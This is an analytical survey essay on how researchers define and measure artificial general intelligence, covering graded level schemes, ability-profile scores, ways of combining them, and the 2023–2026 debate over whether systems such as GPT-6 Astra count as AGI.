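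In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The riddle errors are what one would expect from the objection about coverage, but they are only a small share of all the errors.

The figures do not measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers selected questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. They also do not show that people are more reliable. People answered 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to answer every variant four times.

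People and models differ most clearly in which kinds of questions they get wrong. On the larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%. Models showed the reverse pattern on the final set, scoring 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Compared with models, people have uneven abilities too. On a question about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

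## Graded levels and human ability profiles, 2023–2026

The same machine can prove theorems yet miscount coffee mugs, so a yes-or-no answer about its general intelligence conveys little. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed scales with many levels, or profiles that score each ability separately. These keep more detail, but anyone who wants an overall verdict still has to decide how to combine the scores and which people to compare the machine with.

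### DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues examined nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

1. Define AGI by what a system can do, not by the process behind it.
2. Require both breadth and a high level of performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. Ask whether a system could do the tasks, not whether anyone has put it to work.
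5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are hard to score automatically.
6. Mark stages along the path instead of a single endpoint.

The resulting grid has six levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general. These are some of the systems in it:

| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
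| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1970s program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
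| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish, the protein-folding program AlphaFold | None |

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks, so it may be much better at a few. The September 2025 version renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the September 2023 assessment of language models.

The grid shows how some people who disagree about whether AGI exists could agree about what a chatbot can do but differ over which level counts as AGI. For example, Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, at the Emerging level. They match OpenAI's charter definition to the Exceptional level, three steps higher.

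The grid is less helpful for a system with an uneven profile. Morris and colleagues write that one can show a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But they also expect a general system to fail some tasks, because individual people do. A model that miscounts mugs fails by the stricter rule but may pass by the more lenient one. The lenient rule seems better, since the strict one would exclude many people. However, the lenient rule needs an agreed list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues deliberately left to others.

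Even a narrow system can be hard to assign to a level. "Levels of AGI" rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, although it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. The paper added that the system might be only Competent in ordinary use, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best results.

### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the grid's two columns because forecasting a system's effects requires knowing *how* general it is. A specialised agent is unlikely to cause trouble across many sectors at once, whereas a general one might. Their own scale has five levels above zero:

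| Level | What the agent can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Operate successfully in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Operate successfully in most domains of human cognition | – |
| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task | – |

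This scale separates a Go program from a self-driving car, both of which Morris and colleagues would call narrow. However, the standard drops from "master" to "operate successfully" at G.3. ChatGPT-3.5 had mastered very little by AlphaGo's standard, and would probably not reach G.3 if every level required mastery. The scale therefore needs a fixed level of performance, which the DeepMind grid supplies. Whether a system reaches G.4 also depends on how one counts domains, since translation, summarising and letter-writing could be three domains or one.

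Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level of generality, although Claude could operate a web browser and carry out longer tasks. They record that difference on three other scales, for autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals, and Claude scores one level higher on each. On their account, much of the progress between the two models was in what a system could do within its range of tasks rather than in how wide that range was.

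### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include people who disagree about many things, such as Marcus and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by factor-analyzing people's test scores. The theory has the general factor g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major individual intelligence tests now follow it. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the group started from 16 broad abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones. The remaining ten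 are worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
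| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The definition describes tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. One reasoning task is to sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on whether each choice was right. A storage task is to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

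Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 are for sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, and another 13 are for mathematics and reasoning. Neither model got any points for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because a model has to relearn the context in every conversation. Adam Khoja, a co-author, judged in AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that visual processing and continual learning were the biggest remaining problems.

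In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models. Newer ones would very likely score higher. For example, GPT-5 lost three points on inferring hidden rules, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would earn at least some of them.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published another list of ten faculties in March 2026, drawing more widely on psychology and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. They left speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still recommend measuring it.

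Their method starts by giving the system tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of adults the system outperforms on each faculty. They don't add the ten results together. So far they have illustrated the method only with imaginary systems, partly because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

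Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median on even one faculty as a sign of significant cognitive weakness. This is a surprisingly high standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People's abilities are correlated, but if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, still only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, and the other ten people would count as having a significant weakness. A more sensible test of whether a machine is as general as a typical person would set a lower mark for each faculty, one that most people reach on all ten.

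### How to combine the scores

A system that scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has a higher average, 81%, than one that scores 80% on all ten. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, ranks the second system higher because a single zero makes the product zero.

| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
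| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 1% | 81% | 57% | 1% |
| All ten abilities at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With a pass mark of 80%, the average would count both systems as AGI, but the other two methods would count only the even one. The middle row shows a weakness of the geometric mean. Raising one ability from 0% to 1% raises the result by 57 points, and no test of memory is accurate enough to justify such a jump.

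Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average wrongly lets strengths make up for the complete absence of an essential ability. Fourati puts the different methods into one formula:

AGI_p = (the average of s^p over all abilities)^(1/p)

Here s is the score on an ability and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls further, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's proposed measure averages the results over p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

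Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score, because a single zero would make the geometric mean 0%. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing its zero with a thousandth would give 31%, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because leading models now score over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, while a model that was perfect at everything except storing memories would get only about 38% by Fourati's measure.

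The list of abilities affects a model's overall score as much as the formula does. The older CHC list of 16 abilities counts long-term storage and retrieval as one, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Combining GPT-5's 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval into a single score of 20% would raise its average from 57% to 61% and its geometric mean from zero to 54%, with no change to the model itself.

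Researchers also have to choose how much weight to give each ability. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues mostly leave out. A disembodied model with perfect reasoning and language would score 50%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed CHC theory without AI in mind, but AI researchers chose how to adapt the tests, weight the results and set the pass mark. Evidence for CHC theory does not justify those choices.

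Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total score can mislead. A system could score 90% but be unable to store memories, for example, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Their own threshold of 100% avoids the problem, because a system can reach it only with full marks for everything, whichever formula combines the scores. The formula does affect whether a system meets a lower threshold and how close it seems to general intelligence.

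The right formula probably depends on how tasks use the abilities. If each ability were needed for a separate tenth of all work, a system missing one could still do the other nine-tenths, and an average would describe it well. If nearly every job needed all ten, the same system could do almost nothing, and the lowest score would be more informative. Memory is somewhere in between, since a translator can finish a letter without remembering last month, but a shop manager cannot run a business that way. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers still have to establish how each faculty affects performance in real work.

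### Which people to compare with

A machine's rank can depend heavily on whether researchers compare it with skilled adults, as Morris and colleagues do, or with a representative sample of people, as Burnell and colleagues propose.

Suppose 2% of a representative sample know Finnish, and a system translates it better than 20% of those who do. The system is at the 20th percentile among people who know Finnish, well short of the Competent level. But it is above the 98th percentile of the whole sample, because it also outperforms the 98% who know no Finnish.

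Morris and colleagues also compare the system with different skilled adults for each task. It has to match the median lawyer at law and the median programmer at programming. If the tasks include much professional work, no human would qualify as Competent, because nobody has so many professions. Competent AGI would then resemble a workforce more than a person. That may be useful to economists, but "Competent" sounds like a lower standard.

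The well-educated adult is also an idealisation. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test, including calculus, musical judgement and chemistry, not just someone with a degree. Most graduates would presumably score lower, but Hendrycks and colleagues publish no human scores for comparison. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals for lacking robust human scores. A blind graduate would lose nearly all the points for visual processing and some for visual memory, yet nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

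Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define generality. This goes too far for practical purposes, because a comparison with a stated group on stated tasks is clear. But the argument is a good reason to distrust the phrase when nobody has named the group.

### Whether a human list suits machines

Factor analysis detects only abilities that differ between people, so a list based on people's scores can miss an ability that everyone has, such as knowing that a cup still exists when it is behind a box. A machine may lack that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the risk of missing such abilities by adding tests of common sense and of judging whether events in a video are physically possible.

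A list of abilities based on people can also include some that matter less in a machine. GPT-5 lost seven of the ten points for speed, partly on tests such as reacting to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse. Faster hardware might recover some of those points without improving the model's judgement or knowledge. Burnell and colleagues expect machines to have abilities that don't fit their list, and mention lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Neither list includes such abilities, so a machine could become more versatile without its score changing.

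The two approaches differ most on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it the way psychologists divide human memory. Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time, because the division into short-term and long-term stores may be specific to brains. A model that reads its own notes from last week might do well under the second approach but get little credit for storage under the first.

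Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for tools and workarounds that substitute for abilities a model lacks. One is to put all of a project's documents into the context window, the text a model can work with at one time, because the model cannot remember them otherwise. Another is to search the web for facts the model cannot recall reliably. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and fail on work that builds up over weeks, and that retrieving documents does not replace learning from experience.

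Researchers could test whether notes and long contexts fail over weeks by giving an agent a month's work. If the agent did the work as well as a person, the remaining objection would be that it had used the wrong kind of memory. That objection would judge the agent by its mechanism, and Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both reject criteria of that kind.

Tools spoil a test that aims to isolate one ability. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures its searching instead of its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison have the same tools. Morris and colleagues would decide case by case which tools those people get, according to how people really work. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids,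 because that is the realistic alternative.

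## The dispute over whether general AI has arrived, 2023–2026

Hendrycks and colleagues give full marks only for mastery of every area they test. People who say that AGI already exists usually set a much lower standard. They argue that an ordinary person has general intelligence without being an expert at anything, so it is unfair to demand more of a machine.

### The case that general AI exists

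In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already had the most important parts of AGI. The chatbots could discuss any topic that people had written about online, in dozens of languages, and could do jobs as different as summarising a report and dealing with a customer. Some also handled images or sound. Most importantly, a user could describe a task that the designers had never thought of. One example in the essay is a request for "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters (such as "give" and "take"). By this standard, a system is narrow if it can do only the tasks its engineers had in mind, however many there are, so Gato would be narrow despite its 604 tasks.

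Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the chatbots with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it to repeat steps and choose between alternatives, which earlier calculating machines could not do. It now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and they expect people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way. The comparison illustrates well how a system can be broad before it performs at a high level. But Turing had shown that a computer of ENIAC's kind could do any later computer's work if it had enough storage and time. Nobody has shown anything similar for language models, and there is little reason to think that GPT-4 could do what GPT-6 does if given more time.

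Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguished two kinds of criticism. Prescriptive critics hold that a general system must work in a certain way, such as by manipulating explicit symbols, however well it performs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that a good test should be enough, and that if it isn't, we should improve the test. Empirical critics predict that a method will fail, and are wrong if it succeeds. Marcus had long argued that AI needs explicit symbols. In a September 2026 post, quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he found it vindicating that GPT-6 Astra creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could claim vindication too, since they had written that neural networks can learn symbolic representations without engineers building them in.

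Sloan dates AGI to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020. Sloan imagines taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 to the paper's authors just after they published it, and is sure they would have said the models were obviously AGI. The thought experiment is useful because the people judging the models are not yet used to the technology. However, people can overrate a machine when they first see it. Kasparov sensed a new kind of intelligence in Deep Blue until he learned how it had chosen its move, and GPT-3's authors would have needed more than an afternoon to find out what the newer models do badly.

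*AGI is Here* (2026), a widely discussed blog post, applies criteria that its author would have chosen in 2018. A system must reason about new things, make plans, pursue goals, and be flexible enough to attempt most tasks a human can do. The post concludes that the models of February 2026 were "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the label. One reader replied that a system is narrow if a typical person can do even one computer task that it cannot. Under this rule, as under the stricter of DeepMind's two, many people would not count as generally intelligent.

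### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson reported for the University of California that they do not require such a system to be perfect, know every subject, work like a brain or surpass people.

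Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that leading models have reached the lower two, and point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

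We may be right to ask for less evidence of intelligence from people than from machines. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued this in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation apples. Similarly, we know a lot about how people come to give sensible answers, and we know that engineers built language models to produce text like ours. Maudlin is right that this background matters, but it justifies testing machines more thoroughly, not ignoring the results. He also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent.

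The engineer Karthik Duraisamy notes in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (2026) that the definition is ambiguous. If "a human" means the best expert in each field, no individual human qualifies. Duraisamy agrees with much of the commentary but prefers a weaker label, "AjoGI", for systems that match experts at many cognitive tasks and fail at others. In his view, full AGI is close but has not arrived.

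### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later pick Astra as the model that began AGI. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a concept tied to the company's mission. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He also called AGI an "almost blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently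 called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. According to Fortune (2026), he said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. It was his second such declaration of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, TechSpot reports. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive and complained that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The incentive is a good reason to check Huang's claim, but it does not show that he is wrong. The lack of a definition is more serious, because the claim cannot be checked without one.

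Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions. She said that deciding what work is "economically valuable" involves a value judgement and favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by, but that argument counts equally against saying that Astra is not AGI.

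### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. A week after the release, it assessed Astra against the tests researchers had proposed. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it cited evidence from earlier GPT models instead of new results. The other rows below match older tests from its list with Astra's most relevant results.

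| Test | What the machine must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Converse like a person | From earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something that its designers cannot explain from its design | From earlier GPT models |
| Psychometric testing | Do well on the many kinds of test that psychologists give people | 97.6% on very hard mathematics, but no full set of scores |
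| Piaget–MacGyver Room | Solve any problem that an examiner can set using the objects in a room | High scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar games are much simpler |
| Coffee test | Enter a stranger's home and make coffee | None; Astra has no body |
| Robot Student Test | Enrol at a university and earn a degree | 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions |
| Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench |

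The Lovelace Test may be too easy for a neural network to pass. Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed it in 2001 to exclude programs whose cleverness came from their programmers. OpenAI's engineers can explain how they trained Astra, but they cannot trace how its parameters produced most of its sentences. If that is enough to pass, the test measures the engineers' ignorance, and a model that passes now could fail once they have better methods of tracing its reasoning.

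The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the Employment Test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do. A machine can therefore meet it partially, but success at separate tasks is weak evidence that a machine can do a whole job. Someone who can complete 41% of an office's tasks may be unable to hold any job there. The evidence about Astra is weakest for tests that require a body or take months.

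### What critics say is missing

Marcus and Ernest Davis answered the *Noema* essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig within days, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). They denied that being useful for many purposes makes something intelligent. Scientists developed the World Wide Web for sharing papers, and people later used it for shopping, but nobody calls it AGI. The analogy is imperfect, because people do the shopping and the web only connects them, whereas a language model does the translating itself. Marcus and Davis had a stronger objection to the claim that models were competent at "pretty much any information task". They said that models could not count, reliably follow the rules of chess, or write a biography without inventing facts, and were worse than Davis or Marcus's nine-year-old at multiplying five-digit numbers.

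Some of these failures have disappeared. An agent that can run a program now multiplies five-digit numbers easily. Reliability is still a problem on longer tasks, as Astra's failure on more than a quarter of OSWorld 2.0 suggests. Chen and colleagues reply that people also confidently assert false memories. Critics on *Daily Nous* accepted this but thought the models' errors were of a different kind. One wrote that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of their answers are shaky, while a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. People vary widely in how well they can judge their own answers, and many are confidently wrong. This ability matters more for deciding whether to trust a system than for deciding whether it is general.

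**Learning from experience** is harder for language models, which normally retain what they learn during use only as text. In a long programming session, compaction can lose details such as why a repair failed. OpenAI has given Astra an experimental feature that keeps notes and lets it search earlier parts of the session. Brockman said that writing things down had worked surprisingly well, and he considers it a minor detail whether memories are stored in notes or in parameters. There is less evidence of learning over longer periods. Huxiu points out that Astra discards the shorthand it invents for a game instead of building on it in later tasks.

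Nearly everyone can learn from experience. After brain surgery in 1953, however, an American named Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence, but he could not live independently, so this kind of memory loss can greatly limit what an intelligent being can do.

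Joscha Bach's complaint about slow learning concerns **economy of data**. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would reason better than a person after reading far less. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large models on more than 10 trillion, roughly 100,000 times as many. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as someone who took a year. That is true of how well they play, but the faster player is clearly the better learner, and Bach's complaint is about learning. Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games suggest that it learns much more economically after training. Almost every child learns a language from a tiny fraction of a model's data, so economy of data in training is the clearest example of an ability that people have and language models lack.

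The case about **originality** is weaker. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. By then an internal OpenAI model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that no mathematician had found. Goertzel may mean a rarer kind of originality, such as founding a new field. Nobody has shown that Astra can do that, but hardly anyone can. Goertzel has spent decades in research, and a machine that could do everything he can would be far more capable than a typical adult.

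Sloan and *AGI is Here* both concede that models cannot yet do much in the physical world, such as making a peanut butter sandwich. Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking could hardly move and was no less intelligent for it, and that we would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues had defined AGI by the tasks humans can do, so they could not dismiss physical tasks as a human bias. Another philosopher, Will Conner, thought they had misunderstood the argument about bodies, which he took to be that a general intelligence must adapt to feedback from its surroundings, as Hawking did. An agent that uses a computer gets some feedback of this kind, but not from physical surroundings.

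In the coffee test, as the Scientific American article describes it, the machine must make the coffee itself. A fairer version would separate knowing what to do from being able to move. A paralysed person could watch through a camera and tell a helper which cupboards to open and what to try when the coffee machine leaks. If a language model could do the same in many unfamiliar kitchens, its remaining weakness would be a lack of hands. Otherwise, giving it a robot's body would not be enough.

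Conner also asked whether a system can be general without forming its own goals. Chen and colleagues accept that even agents usually start work only when somebody asks them to. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions. An oracle could be intelligent, but choosing what to work on is itself a cognitive task, so the comparison does not show that an oracle could do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

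### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it ever since, so the proof is an excellent example of the breakthroughs in Chen and colleagues' highest tier. It greatly strengthens the case that AI can be original.

The proof is very weak evidence of breadth. If a person had proved the hypothesis, we would rightly assume that they could also follow a film, plan a journey and count the mugs on a table, because nearly everyone who can do advanced mathematics can do those things. That assumption is based on experience with people, and the leading models that month still made mistakes counting mugs. Hofstadter made a similar assumption about chess in 1979, and Deep Blue showed that it does not hold for machines. The systems that do mathematics in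 2026 are much broader than Deep Blue, but we know this from their other work, not from the proof.

Such a proof is also not necessary for general intelligence, since hardly anyone could have produced it. Nine months earlier, Chen and colleagues had declared that AGI existed.

### Giving up the term

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the term AGI is now doing harm. She describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, people could use the term to indicate where AI was heading without agreeing on an exact definition. Now AI satisfies some definitions and falls well short of others, so the term no longer indicates a direction.

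This became a problem only recently, Toner explains, because AI's abilities are so uneven that it can meet the definitions years apart. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met them all at about the same time. As it is, three people may believe they are discussing the same thing when one means a 2025 model with a few tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without us, and the third means a conscious copy of a human brain.

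Toner recommends naming the change one has in mind. Someone worried about unemployment could talk about AI that is as adaptable as people, and someone worried about losing control could talk about AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Other possible milestones are AI that fully automates AI research and AI with moral status. These descriptions make it clearer why each milestone matters, though "as adaptable as people" could cause the same arguments as "general". Toner would keep "superintelligence" for now, because it is still far enough away to serve as a landmark. One reader replied that people had already begun to use that word more loosely too.

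Hanna and Bender argue that AGI was never a useful idea. They wrote in 2025 that the term lacks a precise meaning and does not refer to any particular technology that is about to appear. In their view, it works as a promise that encourages politicians to expect a program for predicting words to fix homelessness or climate change, and to spend public money or hold back regulation accordingly. They made a related complaint in a 2023 podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, whose description calls the *Noema* essay "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

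Their political worry does not depend on the term being meaningless. That claim is harder to defend, because many vague words still have clear cases. A pocket calculator is not AGI, and a machine that could learn and do every human job would be, by almost any definition.

Sloan shares the suspicion that companies benefit from a goal that stays slightly out of reach, since it can always justify a little more money and electricity, but proposes the opposite remedy, which is for everyone to agree that AGI is here. The companies could then no longer promise that it will soon bring utopia, and would have to explain what their existing products are good for. This tactic is clever, but it is no more evidence that AGI exists than Huang's commercial reason for saying so.

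### Facts and words

Asking two people to predict what a system will do is one way to find out whether they disagree about facts. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that someone could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Brockman might well make the same prediction. If so, they agree that Astra has such gaps and differ over whether a system with them can be called AGI.

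| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can an agent do a month of ordinary office work as well as a typical clerk? | Giving both of them the work |
| Do written notes let an agent improve from one month to the next? | Testing the same agent repeatedly |
| Can a model guide a helper around a strange kitchen? | Trying it in many kitchens |
| Does a system that needed 10 trillion words of training count as general? | A decision about whether "general" includes efficient learning |
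| Does a system without a body count? | A decision about which human tasks to include |
| Which people must it match? | Choosing a human comparator |

Marcus and Agüera y Arcas disagreed about both the facts and the definition of general intelligence. Marcus and Davis had good counterexamples to the claim that the chatbots of 2023 could competently do nearly any information task. They also accused the essay of lowering the standard for AGI, and reported that Shane Legg, who had suggested the name to Goertzel, agreed. Gubrud's 1997 definition supports them, since it required machines that could replace people in almost any industrial or military job. Agüera y Arcas and Sloan rely instead on the contrast with narrow AI that made Goertzel and his friends want a new name. A chatbot that can attempt almost any task in text counts as general by that contrast, even if it would be a poor replacement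 for most workers.

Forrester in turn accuses Marcus of raising the standard for AGI. Marcus helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, and completing some of those would win a major prize. The accusation is fair if Marcus treats the tasks as requirements for AGI. It does not help Huang much, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories under the easier definition, and nobody has published a full set of scores for Astra.

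Better tests probably won't settle Maudlin's disagreement with Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues hold that a system has a model of the world if it can say what would happen in different circumstances. Searle's man in the Chinese room could produce those answers by following rules, and Searle would still deny that the man understood them. Two people could agree on everything Astra will ever do, and on how its parameters produce that behavior, and still disagree about whether it understands anything.

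## Why observers revise their standards when machines succeed

Complaints like Forrester's, that critics keep raising the standard for machines, go back at least to about 1970. Around then, the computer scientist Larry Tesler made a remark that Hofstadter later printed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler writes in his CV that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

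The misquotation describes a real but different change, in which a program can lose the label "AI" without anyone deciding that its task needs no intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the problems nobody has solved. Reading printed text and recognising speech counted as AI research until programs did them well, and then as ordinary software. Tesler's own wording is about intelligence itself and describes the AI effect.

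### Three explanations

Tesler thought people were defending human uniqueness. In his view, many define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence. McCorduck thought that "thinking" has a social definition, not a scientific one. She associated the old question of whether machines can think with a generation of Western intellectuals who "took their identity mainly from their intelligence". She added that neither machines nor most people think like Einstein.

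Marvin Minsky argued that intelligence loses its mystery once we know the method. In 1961 he wrote that the word meant little more to him than "performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared this to mathematics, where a theorem can seem trivial once you fully understand the proof. Rodney Brooks likewise said in 2002 that people call a piece of AI mere computation as soon as someone has worked it out. Turing had made a related point in 1948 about finding out a machine's rules.

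People may also revise their standards because a machine's success teaches them something about the task. On this explanation, people used to overestimate what chess requires and learned otherwise from Deep Blue's success. Hofstadter wrote that each new step in AI seems to produce no agreed example of real intelligence but "merely reveals what real intelligence is not" (quoted on Quotewise). American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that we might stop bragging about how smart our machines are and instead marvel at how much they do without genuine intelligence.

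| Explanation | What would support it | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of human uniqueness | People revise more when an ability matters to their picture of humanity, whether or not they know how the machine works | Some reactions to AI art |
| Loss of mystery | People revise when they find out how a machine works, and would do the same for a brain | Kasparov on Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice |
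| Learning about the task | People revise when a machine does the task without the other abilities they had expected it to need | Hofstadter on chess in 1996 |

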